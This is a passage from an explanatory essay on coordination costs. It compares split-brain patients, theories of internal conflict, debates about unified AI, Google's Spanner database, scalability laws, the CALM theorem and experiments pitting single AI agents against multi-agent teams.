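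The remaining fibres normally link visual areas, so the researchers expected BT to fail the tests of touch. In one test, they touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to show the same place on the other hand. BT got all ten right. The other three patients got 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although they did well when they could answer with the touched hand. BT also named objects by touch, followed spoken instructions and copied patterns of blocks equally or almost equally well with either hand.

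The patient who scored 4 out of 30, known as TJ, said she felt nothing when the researchers put an object in her left hand. But she could locate touches on that hand perfectly, as long as she answered with the same hand. When her right hand struggled to arrange blocks, she said something was wrong with her eyesight. Her left hand then did the task easily.

Bekir and colleagues take the results as evidence for the classic account and against Pinto's, but they ran very few trials. One patient with a complete cut named three of five objects in his left hand, which they counted as chance although a guesser would average one. BT is also a single case. He had six years to recover before the tests, and other patients with similar surgery did worse when tested sooner.

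BT's scans support the behavioural results. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a companion study, found that his hemispheres still worked together as one network, while a complete cut severely disrupted that network in other patients. A brain may therefore need far fewer than 200 million fibres to act as one. But the behavioural tests required BT to report very little information, such as how many fingers the experimenter was holding up, so they can't show whether he lost anything on tasks that need the hemispheres to exchange a lot of information quickly.

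A complete cut clearly reduces speed. In a standard test, people press a button when a light flashes. People with intact brains are only a few milliseconds slower when the flash is on the opposite side from the hand, because the fastest fibres are much quicker than the average ones. *Interhemispheric Integration after Callosotomy*, which combines 50 years of results, puts the difference at 36 to 61 milliseconds after a complete cut.

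### Conflict inside one head

The brain's losses described so far come from delay and missing information. Yudkowsky cited whole brains as systems whose parts don't seem to have conflicting aims, but people often feel torn, and some theorists think the brain really does contain competing interests.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a collection of simple processes he called agents, none of which can think alone. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent named Builder uses others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks the tower down, and both compete with hunger and tiredness. Minsky suggested that an agent loses influence while those below it are in conflict. If the child can't choose between building and wrecking, hunger may win and the child goes off to eat.

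Experiments have found a kind of competition in the brain. Cisek and Kalaska (2005) recorded neurons in monkeys while the monkeys could see two places they might have to reach for. Neurons for both movements were active at once until a cue showed which was correct, and then the activity for the wrong one faded. But both movements served the same purpose, getting a reward. A chess program that compares two moves has just as much internal competition without any conflict of aims. Minsky's book is a sketch of how a mind could work, and nobody has found anything as specific as Builder in a brain.

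The psychiatrist George Ainslie found a conflict of aims between the same person's present and future selves. In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argued that people and animals discount future rewards along a curve called a hyperbola. If a reward is worth *A* now, its value after a delay *D* is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose *k* is 0.2 per day, and a student can have a party worth 60 in ten days or a good exam result worth 100 in fifteen. Today the party is worth 60/3 = 20 and the exam result 100/4 = 25, so the student plans to stay in and study. On the night of the party, it is worth 60 and the exam result only 100/2 = 50, so the student goes out. Nothing has changed except the date.

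Ainslie thinks people control such impulses by bargaining with their future selves. The student expects that giving in tonight will make it easier to give in next time, and so treats tonight's decision as a choice about the whole series. Suppose the same choice will come up every ten days, and tonight's decision will settle the next three as well. At the moment of temptation, the four parties are worth about 101 in total and the four exam results about 104. The student now stays in, but only while expecting to stay in on the later nights too. Going out once can make every later party more tempting.

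Kirby and Guastello (2001) found some support for this. Students choosing between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones became more patient when they thought of each choice as one of a series. But many people don't change their minds in the way the curve predicts. When Halevy (2015) asked people to choose between payments and then asked again later, about half made consistent choices.

Brain scans have also produced mixed results. McClure, Laibson and colleagues (2004) reported that one set of brain areas responded especially to immediate rewards, while others responded to rewards at any delay, which suggested two competing systems. Kable and Glimcher (2007) found instead that activity in several of the same areas tracked how much each person valued a reward, whether immediate or delayed. Their evidence suggests that the conflict is between judgements one system makes at different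 times, rather than between an impulsive part of the brain and a patient one.

If that is right, a machine could avoid the problem by discounting exponentially, so that a reward loses the same percentage of its value with each day of delay. Two rewards five days apart would then always keep the same relative value, and the student's preference would never reverse. Ainslie's theory therefore makes the brain a weaker example of a mind without internal conflict, but it does not show that every single mind must have such conflict.

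### Would one large AI need markets?

*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on LessWrong, uses the brain to argue that economists misunderstand advanced AI. People need prices and contracts because they learn slowly, have trouble trusting each other and can't share what is in their heads. On this view, a general AI could gain a new skill by copying weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. One model could absorb the abilities of all the others, and it would not need an internal market, just as the brain's two hemispheres don't. The essay also notes that a few general models do almost everything best, and that specialised models rarely stay ahead of them for long.

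The essay was a reply to Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who had argued that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation and competition (Krier, 2025). He thought the idea of one genius model left out the cost of running it and the limits of its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. He expected much of the remaining progress to come from organising models better, and rules for settling conflicts between them to start to matter.

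*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, develops this view. It suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with different skills. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them, and a coordinator write the summary. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so cheaper specialists would have plenty of work. But the paper also accepts part of the essay's case. AI agents can exchange far more information than people, and copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims. A coordinator could also deal with each agent directly, without layers of managers.

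Several commenters on the essay doubted that AIs could share everything they knew. One agent can paste its notes into another's context window, but the window eventually fills up. Training the knowledge into the weights might make the model forget something else. Another commenter compared copied skills to software libraries, which programmers can download in seconds but then have to fit into their own programs and check for malicious code.

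The essay's author replied that agents could share summaries, and that most jobs need little special knowledge, since people become competent at them within about three years. A critic answered that the best models can do nearly any job, but not all at once, because each job needs its own instructions and private documents. A thousand copies working in a thousand companies would know different things, and might come to differ in other ways too.

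Experiments suggest that skills can be copied between AI models, within limits. Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, trained copies of one model on different tasks and then added together the resulting changes in their weights. The combined model lost little accuracy with two skills and more with eight. This method transfers skills far better than a human teacher can, but it depended on the copies having started from the same model.

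Commenters also questioned the claim about the brain. One thought it would be shocking if a network whose parts had different objectives contained nothing like trade. Another agreed, but expected the trade to be between more abstract parts than the hemispheres. The brain does seem to have something like prices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices. If a monkey treated one drop of the first juice as equal to three of the second, some neurons responded about equally to both offers. Hayek thought even a single mind would need such internal prices.

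The essay is therefore probably right that hemispheres don't bargain, but it goes too far in claiming that a unified AI would think with "perfect internal coordination". Even healthy hemispheres lose some efficiency when they pass information to each other, and a large AI could have similar losses even if it needed no contracts.

### From many minds to one

In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that highly connected minds could become more specialised and more unified at the same time. He distinguishes between working out an answer from scratch and reusing one someone has already found. As a civilisation learns more, a growing share of its thinking should be reuse. He pictures its knowledge as a sphere, with new problems on the surface and solved ones inside. If the radius doubles, the surface area quadruples and the volume grows eightfold.

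Humans evolved to survive without libraries or trade networks, so each person has a broad set of abilities. Millidge expects that minds able to exchange thoughts directly would lose this breadth and depend on one another, much as a liver cell depends on the rest of the body. The merged mind would have the general abilities its parts had lost and would look like one agent from outside, though to each part the arrangement would look like extreme outsourcing.

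It is unclear how far minds would merge as communication improves, because better communication makes deals with outsiders easier as well as internal coordination. Millidge notes that firms have grown larger as communications improved, although outsourcing also became easier. Old knowledge also needs upkeep, and some minds might prefer to stay independent. He thinks selection would work against that preference in the long run, but calls the whole argument speculative.

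His comparison with the body depends on shared interests as well as bandwidth. A body's cells cooperate partly because they share nearly all their genes, and cancer begins when mutations make some of them multiply at the expense of the rest. Minds with different origins would not start with such a shared interest, and would need some other way to make their aims agree before they merged.

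## Google's Spanner: making many machines act as one

Spanner is a database built by Google that runs on thousands of machines in data centres around the world but has to give the same answers as a single machine would. Google uses it for Gmail, YouTube and its advertising business. Mathur and Singh (2024) wrote in *Spanner in 2024* that it handled over four billion queries per second at peak and more than 15 exabytes (15 billion gigabytes) of data.

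Spanner's machines have no interests of their own, so the system has no agency problems. Any coordination losses must come from distance, delay and failure. Engineers can measure these losses to the millisecond, far more precisely than anyone can measure them in a brain or a ministry.

### Why Google keeps several copies

A database on one machine needs no coordination, but it stops whenever that machine fails. In October 2026 a London data centre lost its mains power and its emergency generators didn't start. Google Cloud (2026) reported that services with no copy outside the affected zone were down for about five and a half hours. Many databases with a copy in another zone switched to it automatically, although some took up to 95 minutes to start switching because the notification arrived late.

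Copies also help distant users. Someone in Sydney who queries a database in London, about 17,000 km away, waits at least 170 milliseconds for each answer, while a copy in Sydney could answer almost at once. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) explains that users can read data faster when a copy is nearby, but that changes take longer when the copies are further apart, because each change has to travel between them. Google's advertising database, F1, had two copies on the west coast of the United States and three on the east coast.

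### One change, step by step

Spanner divides its data into groups and keeps several copies of each group, with one copy acting as leader. The copies use a method called Paxos to reach consensus, which means that separate machines agree on one value or one order of events despite delays and failures.

Suppose an advertiser raises a budget from $100 to $150, and there are five copies of the record. Judd (2023), in *Spanner under the hood*, describes the steps:

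1. The leader, having locked the record so that nothing else can change it, gives the change a timestamp.
2. It sends the change to the other copies and waits until a majority have accepted it. With five copies, that means three, including the leader.
3. It waits until the timestamp is certainly in the past.
4. It tells the copies to apply the change.
5. It releases the lock.
6. It confirms the change to the advertiser.

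A majority is enough because any two majorities of five share at least one copy. If the leader fails, its replacement has to contact a majority, which includes a copy that has recorded the new budget. The change therefore survives if any two of the five copies fail.

The third step is necessary because no two clocks agree exactly. Suppose the advertiser pauses a campaign and then withdraws the money for it. Different machines handle the two changes, and the second machine's clock is slow. If the first change gets a timestamp of 1,000 and the second gets 995, a report on the account as of time 995 will show the campaign still running with no money.

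Google's clock service, TrueTime, uses GPS receivers and atomic clocks. It gives the time as a range that should always contain the true time. The leader timestamps a change with the latest time in the range. It then waits until even the earliest possible time is later than the timestamp, which takes about eight milliseconds if the range extends four milliseconds either way. Any change that someone makes after seeing the first will then have a later timestamp.

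In tests with data centres less than a millisecond apart, Corbett and colleagues found that a write took 14.4 milliseconds on average, about 9 for Paxos and about 5 for the clock wait. The average was the same with one copy or five, because the copies work in parallel. With one server per copy, going from one copy to five raised reads from 13,500 to 50,000 per second, because any up-to-date copy can answer a read. Writes fell from 4,100 to 2,800 per second, because every copy has to carry out every write.

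Delays were longer in real use. Over 24 hours, F1's changes took an average of 72 milliseconds when they involved one group and 103 when they involved several. Much of the variation came from changes that had to wait for each other's locks. Reads took about 9 milliseconds and outnumbered changes by about 340 to 1.

The clocks have improved since then. By 2023, according to Judd, the uncertainty was below one millisecond 99% of the time. The leader can also wait for the clock and for the other copies at the same time, so the clock now hardly ever delays it, though it must still wait for messages to travel between the copies. Cao and Taylor (2026), in *Announcing Spanner Omni*, introduced a version that needs no atomic clocks or GPS, because overlapping the two waits lets Spanner tolerate less exact timekeeping. According to Google Cloud's documentation for that version, *TrueTime and external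 consistency*, clock uncertainty adds no delay as long as it is smaller than the round-trip time of Paxos messages.

### What distance costs

Light covers about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If two machines are 10,000 km apart, a message and its reply take at least

$$\frac{2 \times 10{,}000}{200{,}000} = 0.1 \text{ seconds}$$

The machines can therefore complete at most ten rounds per second if each round depends on the previous round's result. Faster processors can't raise this limit. Spanner handles billions of queries per second only because most of them don't depend on each other.

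Two machines 5,000 km apart could exchange a message and a reply in 50 milliseconds, about as quickly as the brain's hemispheres do through an average fibre. This is weak evidence that a single mind could span a continent, because a neuron fires about five times in that time, while a processor that performs a billion operations per second performs 50 million. For a reply to reach that processor within five operations, the other machine would have to be within half a metre. An operation is much simpler than whatever a brain does in one firing, so the comparison is crude. Still, the faster a mind thinks, the more waiting for messages between its distant parts slows it down, unless those parts act on old information.

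Changes that involve several groups take longer still. Spanner handles them with two-phase commit, in which the leader of every group locks its data and reports that it is ready before any group can finish. In Corbett and colleagues' tests, a commit took an average of 17 milliseconds with one group, 43 with 50 groups and 151 with 200.

Spanner reduces the problem by storing data together if people are likely to use it together. F1 kept its records in bundles, typically one per customer. More than 100 million bundles were stored in one piece, and only 5,950 were split. Like Parnas's modules, this arrangement cuts the number of parts that need to communicate. But about half of F1's changes still involved more than one group.

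### Failed or just slow

In 1985 the computer scientists Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no method can guarantee consensus if messages may take any length of time and even one machine may stop working. The other machines can't tell a failed machine from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead, it may turn out to be working and to have acted on a different decision. They showed that every such method has a starting point from which the outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive, and that an unlucky series of delays can then keep the outcome open indefinitely.

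Paxos never lets the copies settle on two different values, but with bad enough luck it might never settle on any. Spanner gets around this in practice by making assumptions about time. A leader serves a ten-second term, which it keeps renewing. If the leader stops responding, the other copies wait for its term to run out and then elect a new one.

In a test, Corbett and colleagues shut down all the servers in the data centre that contained the leaders of 1,250 groups. Reads fell almost to zero and took about ten seconds to recover. When the leaders had enough warning to hand over leadership first, reads fell by only 3 to 4%. Shorter leadership terms would speed up recovery but require more messages to renew them.

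The system also depends on its clocks not drifting too fast, since two leaders' terms could otherwise overlap. Google's records suggested this risk was small, because faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks.

### When the connection breaks

Suppose the links between Europe and America fail while someone in Paris and someone in New York are both trying to buy the last seat at a concert. If the system sells to both, its records are inconsistent, and if it refuses either of them, it is no longer fully available. Better software can't avoid this choice, because neither side can find out what the other has done. This is the CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. CAP stands for consistency, availability and partition, a break in the network.

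Spanner gives up availability when the network connecting its copies breaks. If three of the five copies are on one side of the break, that side carries on and the other stops accepting changes. If no side has three copies, nobody can change the data until the connection returns. Google makes such breaks rare by using its own network, with several separate fibres to each data centre. Mathur and Singh put Spanner's availability at "five 9s", or 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year.

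By contrast, both hemispheres of a split-brain patient keep working without the connection. Engineers have borrowed the term "split brain" for a computer system in which two disconnected parts both keep operating as if each were in charge.

### Machines that give false answers

This section has so far assumed that machines either work correctly or stop. A faulty or hacked machine can do worse, for example by sending "yes" to one machine and "no" to another. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease studied this problem in the early 1980s and named it after an imaginary group of Byzantine generals, some of whom are traitors. To tolerate *f* machines that behave arbitrarily, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 machines in total.

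Suppose one machine may be faulty. The others can't wait for every machine to reply, because the faulty one may never do so. In a system of three, they therefore have to act on two matching answers. The faulty machine can send "yes" to one working machine and "no" to the other, and if messages between those two are slow, they will act on opposite decisions. In a system of four, they can wait for three matching answers. Any two sets of three share at least two machines, and since only one of those can be faulty, the other won't support both decisions.

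In general, a system of *n* machines can wait for only *n* − *f* answers, and two sets of that size may have only *n* − 2*f* machines in common. To be sure that one of these is honest, *n* − 2*f* has to be greater than *f*, so *n* has to be at least 3*f* + 1. (Digital signatures can reduce the number if messages always arrive on time.)

A system needs five machines to tolerate two that may stop, but seven to tolerate two that may behave arbitrarily, including by sending false messages. As a rough measure of how much trust helps, trustworthy machines would reduce the number needed from seven to five, but messages would still have to travel just as far.

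Paxos is designed for machines that may stop but won't give false answers, so five copies are enough for Spanner. Google is more careful about clocks, and has each machine check several time sources and ignore any that disagree with the rest.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Having five or seven copies does not help if they all fail together. In the London power cut, the generators had a main controller and a standby, which ran the same logic and used the same sensors. The sensors detected voltage on a supply that engineers had disconnected for repairs, so both controllers treated the building as powered and neither started the generators.

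Spanner played a part in a larger failure on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. A policy change with blank fields entered Spanner's tables and was copied to every region within seconds. The program that checks requests to Google Cloud could not handle the blanks and crashed worldwide. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, but full recovery in one of the largest regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes because many copies of the program restarted there at once and overloaded the database.

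The mistake spread so fast because Spanner had kept its copies consistent, as Google designed it to. Google decided to send out such data gradually in future, even where the business wanted it to be the same everywhere almost at once, to give engineers time to catch errors. A single mind whose parts instantly shared every belief would have the same weakness, and might also need to keep some parts out of date on purpose.

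### When more machines do less work

Amdahl's law limits the gain from extra machines but never predicts that they will slow a job down. The computer performance analyst Neil Gunther extended it to cover that case. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics*, a later study of computers and robot swarms, dates his universal scalability law to 1993 (*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) also notes how little attention other researchers have paid to systems past their peak). In the form given by Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, *N* machines do the work of

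$$C(N) = \frac{N}{1 + \sigma(N-1) + \kappa N(N-1)}$$

machines working alone. Contention, *σ*, measures the time machines lose waiting for something that only one can use at a time, such as a locked record. Crosstalk, *κ*, measures the time they lose keeping their information consistent with each other.

Gunther derives the law from a factory with one repairman. Suppose each machine runs for 19 minutes and then needs a one-minute repair. Repairs take up one minute in twenty, so contention is 0.05. In the worst case, all the machines break down together and have to queue. Suppose also that each extra machine in the queue adds 0.12 seconds to every repair, which makes crosstalk 0.0001. The factory's output is then highest when the number of machines is

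$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-\sigma}{\kappa}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.95}{0.0001}} \approx 97$$

At that size, the 97 machines do the work of about 14. The table gives the figures for other sizes, and what they would be with less crosstalk.

| Machines | Output with no crosstalk | Output with crosstalk of 0.00001 | Output with crosstalk of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
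| 308 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 6.6 |

With crosstalk of 0.0001, a thousand machines do less work than ten. Cutting crosstalk to a tenth raises the most productive number of machines to 308 but increases maximum output by only 24%. Halving contention would increase it by about 55%, to 22.4 times that of one machine. A single mind that exchanged information ten times as efficiently as a group might therefore gain less than a group that spent less time waiting for shared resources.

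The earlier example of a 100-hour job follows the same law. Its five serial hours give a contention of 0.05, and its three minutes of conversation per pair give a crosstalk of 0.0005. Gunther compares the crosstalk term to Brooks's law.

The law is less universal than its name suggests, because it assumes, like the 1% model of a growing team, that every member has to deal with every other. Spanner can run on thousands of machines because most operations involve only a few of them.

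### Work that needs no coordination

Some tasks need no coordination, however many machines share them. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) reports that some of the best databases for computers with many processors can spend 90% of their time waiting for coordination. Anna, a database that avoids coordination, ran more than a hundred times as fast. Eliminating a 90% wait could explain only a tenfold gain, so Anna must have had other advantages or was tested on tasks where the other databases waited even longer.

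Hellerstein and Alvaro explain which tasks are like this by comparing two routine jobs. The first is detecting a deadlock, in which programs are stuck waiting for each other. If one machine reports that program A is waiting for B, and another reports that B is waiting for A, the programs are deadlocked, and no later report can change that. The second is deleting data that no program is using. Even if 99 machines report that they aren't using an item, the hundredth may be, so the system can't safely delete it until all 100 have reported.

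Deadlock detection is monotonic, which means that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them. If a program *P* draws conclusions *P*(*S*) from a set of facts *S*, it is monotonic when, for any larger set *T* that includes *S*,

$$S \subseteq T \implies P(S) \subseteq P(T)$$

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") says that a program can run consistently on many machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. "Consistently" means that the final result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive, though answers along the way may be out of date. The machines may still have to send each other data, because the theorem counts messages as coordination only if the program would need them however the data was divided up, even if one machine already had all of it.

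Hellerstein proposed the CALM theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it. Li and Lee (2025), in *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency*, gave another proof, using a simpler model that separates coordination from computation. *Complete CALM* (2026) points out that if a program isn't monotonic, the original result shows that it needs coordination somewhere, but not where, or what that coordination has to achieve. The paper proposes a single criterion to cover these cases and connect CALM with CAP.

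Programmers can sometimes redesign a task to avoid coordination. Amazon's shopping carts, for example, ran on several machines that could receive a customer's requests in different orders. If one received "add the book" before "remove the book" and another received them in reverse, they could disagree about whether the book was in the cart. The solution was to keep two lists, one of additions and one of removals, and never delete anything from either. The machines could then combine their lists in any order and get the same cart. Checkout was harder, because a request might still be on its way. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its earlier requests at checkout, and each machine waits only until it has received them all.

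The same distinction applies to the parts of a mind, even if they all want the same thing. When they are looking for a counterexample to a theorem, any part that finds one can announce it without consulting the rest. But when they are choosing the best available plan or sharing out a fixed budget, a part that hasn't reported yet could change the answer. Members of the World chess team could add sound refutations to Krush's tree at any time and in any order, but the team could play only one move, so they had to stop and vote.

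## Single AI agents tested against teams

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine and reacting to the results. Developers can give a task to a team of agents or to one agent with the whole team's resources. This lets them compare a group with a single mind on equal terms, which psychologists can't do with people.

In December 2025, researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a large version of this experiment, since revised, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, organising the work in five ways. Anthropic withdrew one model before it could be tested on the last two sets, which left 260 combinations. The agents had no pay or careers to protect, so nearly all the losses should come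 from problems of coordination.

### One agent and four kinds of team

The single agent keeps everything it has read and done in one running record. Kim and colleagues compared it with four designs:

- Independent agents each attempt the task alone. A final step joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among the others and checks and combines their results. The others report only to the orchestrator.
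- In a decentralised team, every agent can talk to every other. They debate for several rounds and then settle on an answer.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also send each other some messages.

All five had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total limit on reasoning steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a lone agent. Team members also had to condense what they knew into messages, while a lone agent could look back at its whole record. Yudkowsky expected this loss of information between minds that can't copy their internal representations to each other.

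### Why the task matters so much

The table shows average success rates for three of the five designs, as percentages.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Web browsing | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office work | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Software repair | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line work | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

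In financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator had a success rate of 0.631, compared with 0.349 for a lone agent, a gain of 80.8%. In web browsing, the best team design was the decentralised one, which did 9.2% better than a lone agent. In software repair, all four kinds of team did between 2% and 15% worse. In Minecraft, a video game in which players craft objects from raw materials, a lone agent had a success rate of 0.568. The best teams there, the hybrid ones, had a rate of 0.346, and the worst, made up of independent agents, had a rate of 0.170. Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a lone agent.

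The agents' working records help explain the contrast. A lone agent studying a company's merger searched the news, then the company's official filings, and then spent five more turns following up one thing at a time. In a centralised team, three agents worked in parallel, one on the news and regulation, one on the filings and one on the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

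A Minecraft task is harder to divide. To make a diorite wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. But looking up the recipe takes a single step, and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful.

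Amdahl's law explains why extra agents didn't help with such a task, but not why they made the result worse. That happened because the agents had to split a fixed budget. Suppose a recipe takes six steps in a row and the budget is 12 steps. A lone agent can finish with six steps left to correct mistakes. Three agents get four steps each, so none of them can finish alone, and handing over the work uses up some of those steps.

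### The cost of talking

A lone agent needed an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent agents needed 11.4 in total, 58% more than a lone agent. Decentralised teams needed 263% more, centralised teams 285% more, and hybrid teams 515% more, or 44.3 turns. Despite the extra turns, hybrid teams succeeded about as often as a lone agent, 45% of the time against 47%.

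Hybrid teams also had only a fifth as many successes per token (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Since success rates were similar, the teams must have used about five times as many tokens, so the equal budgets apparently didn't cover all their communication. If so, the comparison favoured teams.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, *T*, grew with the number of agents, *n*, roughly as

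$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

On this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, 22 times as many as one. Doubling a large team would roughly triple its turns, while the number of pairs of agents would quadruple. This is weak support for the premise that coordination work grows faster than the group. The formula comes from averages for five designs with one to four agents, so it mixes the effect of having more agents with the effect of organising them differently.

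A separate test measured the effect of team size more directly, using up to nine agents. Teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's weaker models, did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralised team did best with fewer than seven. Gunther's formula also predicts a best size, but we can't infer much from nine agents about a team of many thousands, such as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes equations.

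Some mistakes occur only in teams, such as misreading a message, disagreeing about who does what or working from different versions of the facts. The rate of these failures was 1.8% in centralised teams, 3.2% in decentralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules for communicating. All the agents were working to complete the task, so loyalty would not have prevented these failures.

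### When a lone agent is already good

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a lone agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents depends on the lone agent's success rate, *P*, measured in standardised units:

$$\text{benefit} \propto 0.040 - 0.236P$$

The benefit reaches zero when *P* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. This is plausible because a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for a team to fix, while the messages use just as many resources. The threshold also correctly predicted the result for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software repair and command-line work.

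But the 0.040 estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the threshold could easily be somewhere else. After Kim and colleagues corrected for testing 19 relationships at once, the evidence for the 0.236 estimate was only suggestive. The result that held up under their strictest tests was that systems do better on tasks a lone agent already does well, which is unsurprising and doesn't show that teams stop helping.

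Six sets of tasks are also too few to separate the effect of a lone agent's ability from the effects of other features of the tasks. A lone agent scored above the threshold on Minecraft planning, but teams did badly there mainly because the steps have to happen in order. On office work, a lone agent scored 63%, well above the threshold, and a decentralised team still did slightly better.

### What "17 times the errors" means

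According to the study, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. The first figure cannot mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers as a lone agent, because a lone agent failed at 47.8% of the software repairs, and a team that failed at all of them would have failed only 2.1 times as often.

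Kim and colleagues estimated the factor of 17.2 from the agents' working records, to measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. But independent agents failed the whole task only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. In software repair, for example, they failed 55.6% of the time, or 1.16 times as often.

An orchestrator seems to catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer. Agents sometimes leave out a fact they established earlier, and the rate of these omissions was 8.3% in centralised teams but between 16% and 25% for lone agents. However, nobody compared the independent agents' answers, which was an unusual handicap. A simple vote might have removed some of the errors without any communication between the agents.

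### Newer models and larger budgets

The overall statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues had held back to test it (an *R*² of 0.373). It was better at ranking designs, and picked the best of the five in 87% of cases. For software repair and command-line work, each combination of AI model and design attempted only 20 tasks, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this uncertainty, but hybrid teams' 2% deficit in software repair could easily be chance. The researchers also didn't adapt their instructions to each model, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

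Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams, using two much newer models, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model built 50 web applications from written specifications, at both medium and maximum reasoning effort. In the teams, a lead agent could hand parts of the work to up to five others at once.

The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as single agents, and only one of the four differences in score was statistically significant. A team of GPT 6 Sol agents at medium effort scored 84.9%, against 77.6% for one agent. This gain came well above the supposed 45% threshold, but the team also cost 2.5 times as much, so it may have done better only because it did more computing. One GPT 6 Sol agent at maximum effort scored 89% and cost $4.82 per application, compared with $3.07 for the team.

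Most of the extra money went on reading, because each helper had its own copy of the specification and its own working notes, which the model had to reread at every step. At maximum effort, Claude's helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, while a single agent read 55 million. Brooks's programmers also had too much to read, in a project workbook that was five feet thick.

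Teams of GPT 6 Sol agents finished in 28 minutes at maximum effort, compared with 38 for a single agent. Claude's teams took 174 minutes, compared with 75 for a single agent. Claude's lead agent usually began by writing down how the parts of the application would fit together, much as Parnas would have advised, but then sent out builders and testers in waves that had to wait for each other.

### Between central and local control

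The comparison between centralised and decentralised teams leaves out intermediate arrangements. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 settings along this range, using the same model and the same five agents throughout.

At one end of the setting's range, a central planner receives the whole request, chooses workers and reviews their results. At the other end, an agent receives the request and decides whether to answer it, split it or forward it to another agent. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and sends each piece at random to either the centralised or the decentralised system. The setting determines the size of the pieces and the chance that each goes to the decentralised system. At 0.2, for example, the pieces are small and each has a 40% chance of going there. At 0.7, the chance is the same but the pieces are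 larger.

The next table shows the average percentage accuracy at each end of the range and at the best setting in between. The team attempted one set of exam questions twice, after practising on different kinds of problem.

| Problems | Fully central | Fully decentralised | Best in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 88.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 |
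| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro), after practice on puzzles | 66.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| The same exam, after practice on similar questions | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 |
| Graduate-level questions (RBench-T) | 55.8 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| SMFR problems | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 |

An intermediate setting did best in five of the six cases. But 13 of the 15 settings were intermediate, so we would expect about five such cases even if the setting made no difference. The last three rows are better evidence, because in them all or nearly all of the intermediate settings beat both extremes.

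Peng and colleagues do not conclude that mixing the two kinds of control caused the gains. The best setting for the exam taken after practice on puzzles used only the decentralised system, and the best one for the SMFR problems used almost only the central one. In both cases a coordinator had first broken the request into pieces, which may explain the gains. The study compares teams only with each other, so we can't tell from it whether one agent would have done better than any of them.

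### Agents that learn to share

Most of these agents had no training in working together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they treat each other as tools, with clear requests and results, but have trouble dealing with each other as long-term equals. Some of the losses in Kim and colleagues' teams may therefore come from this lack of training.

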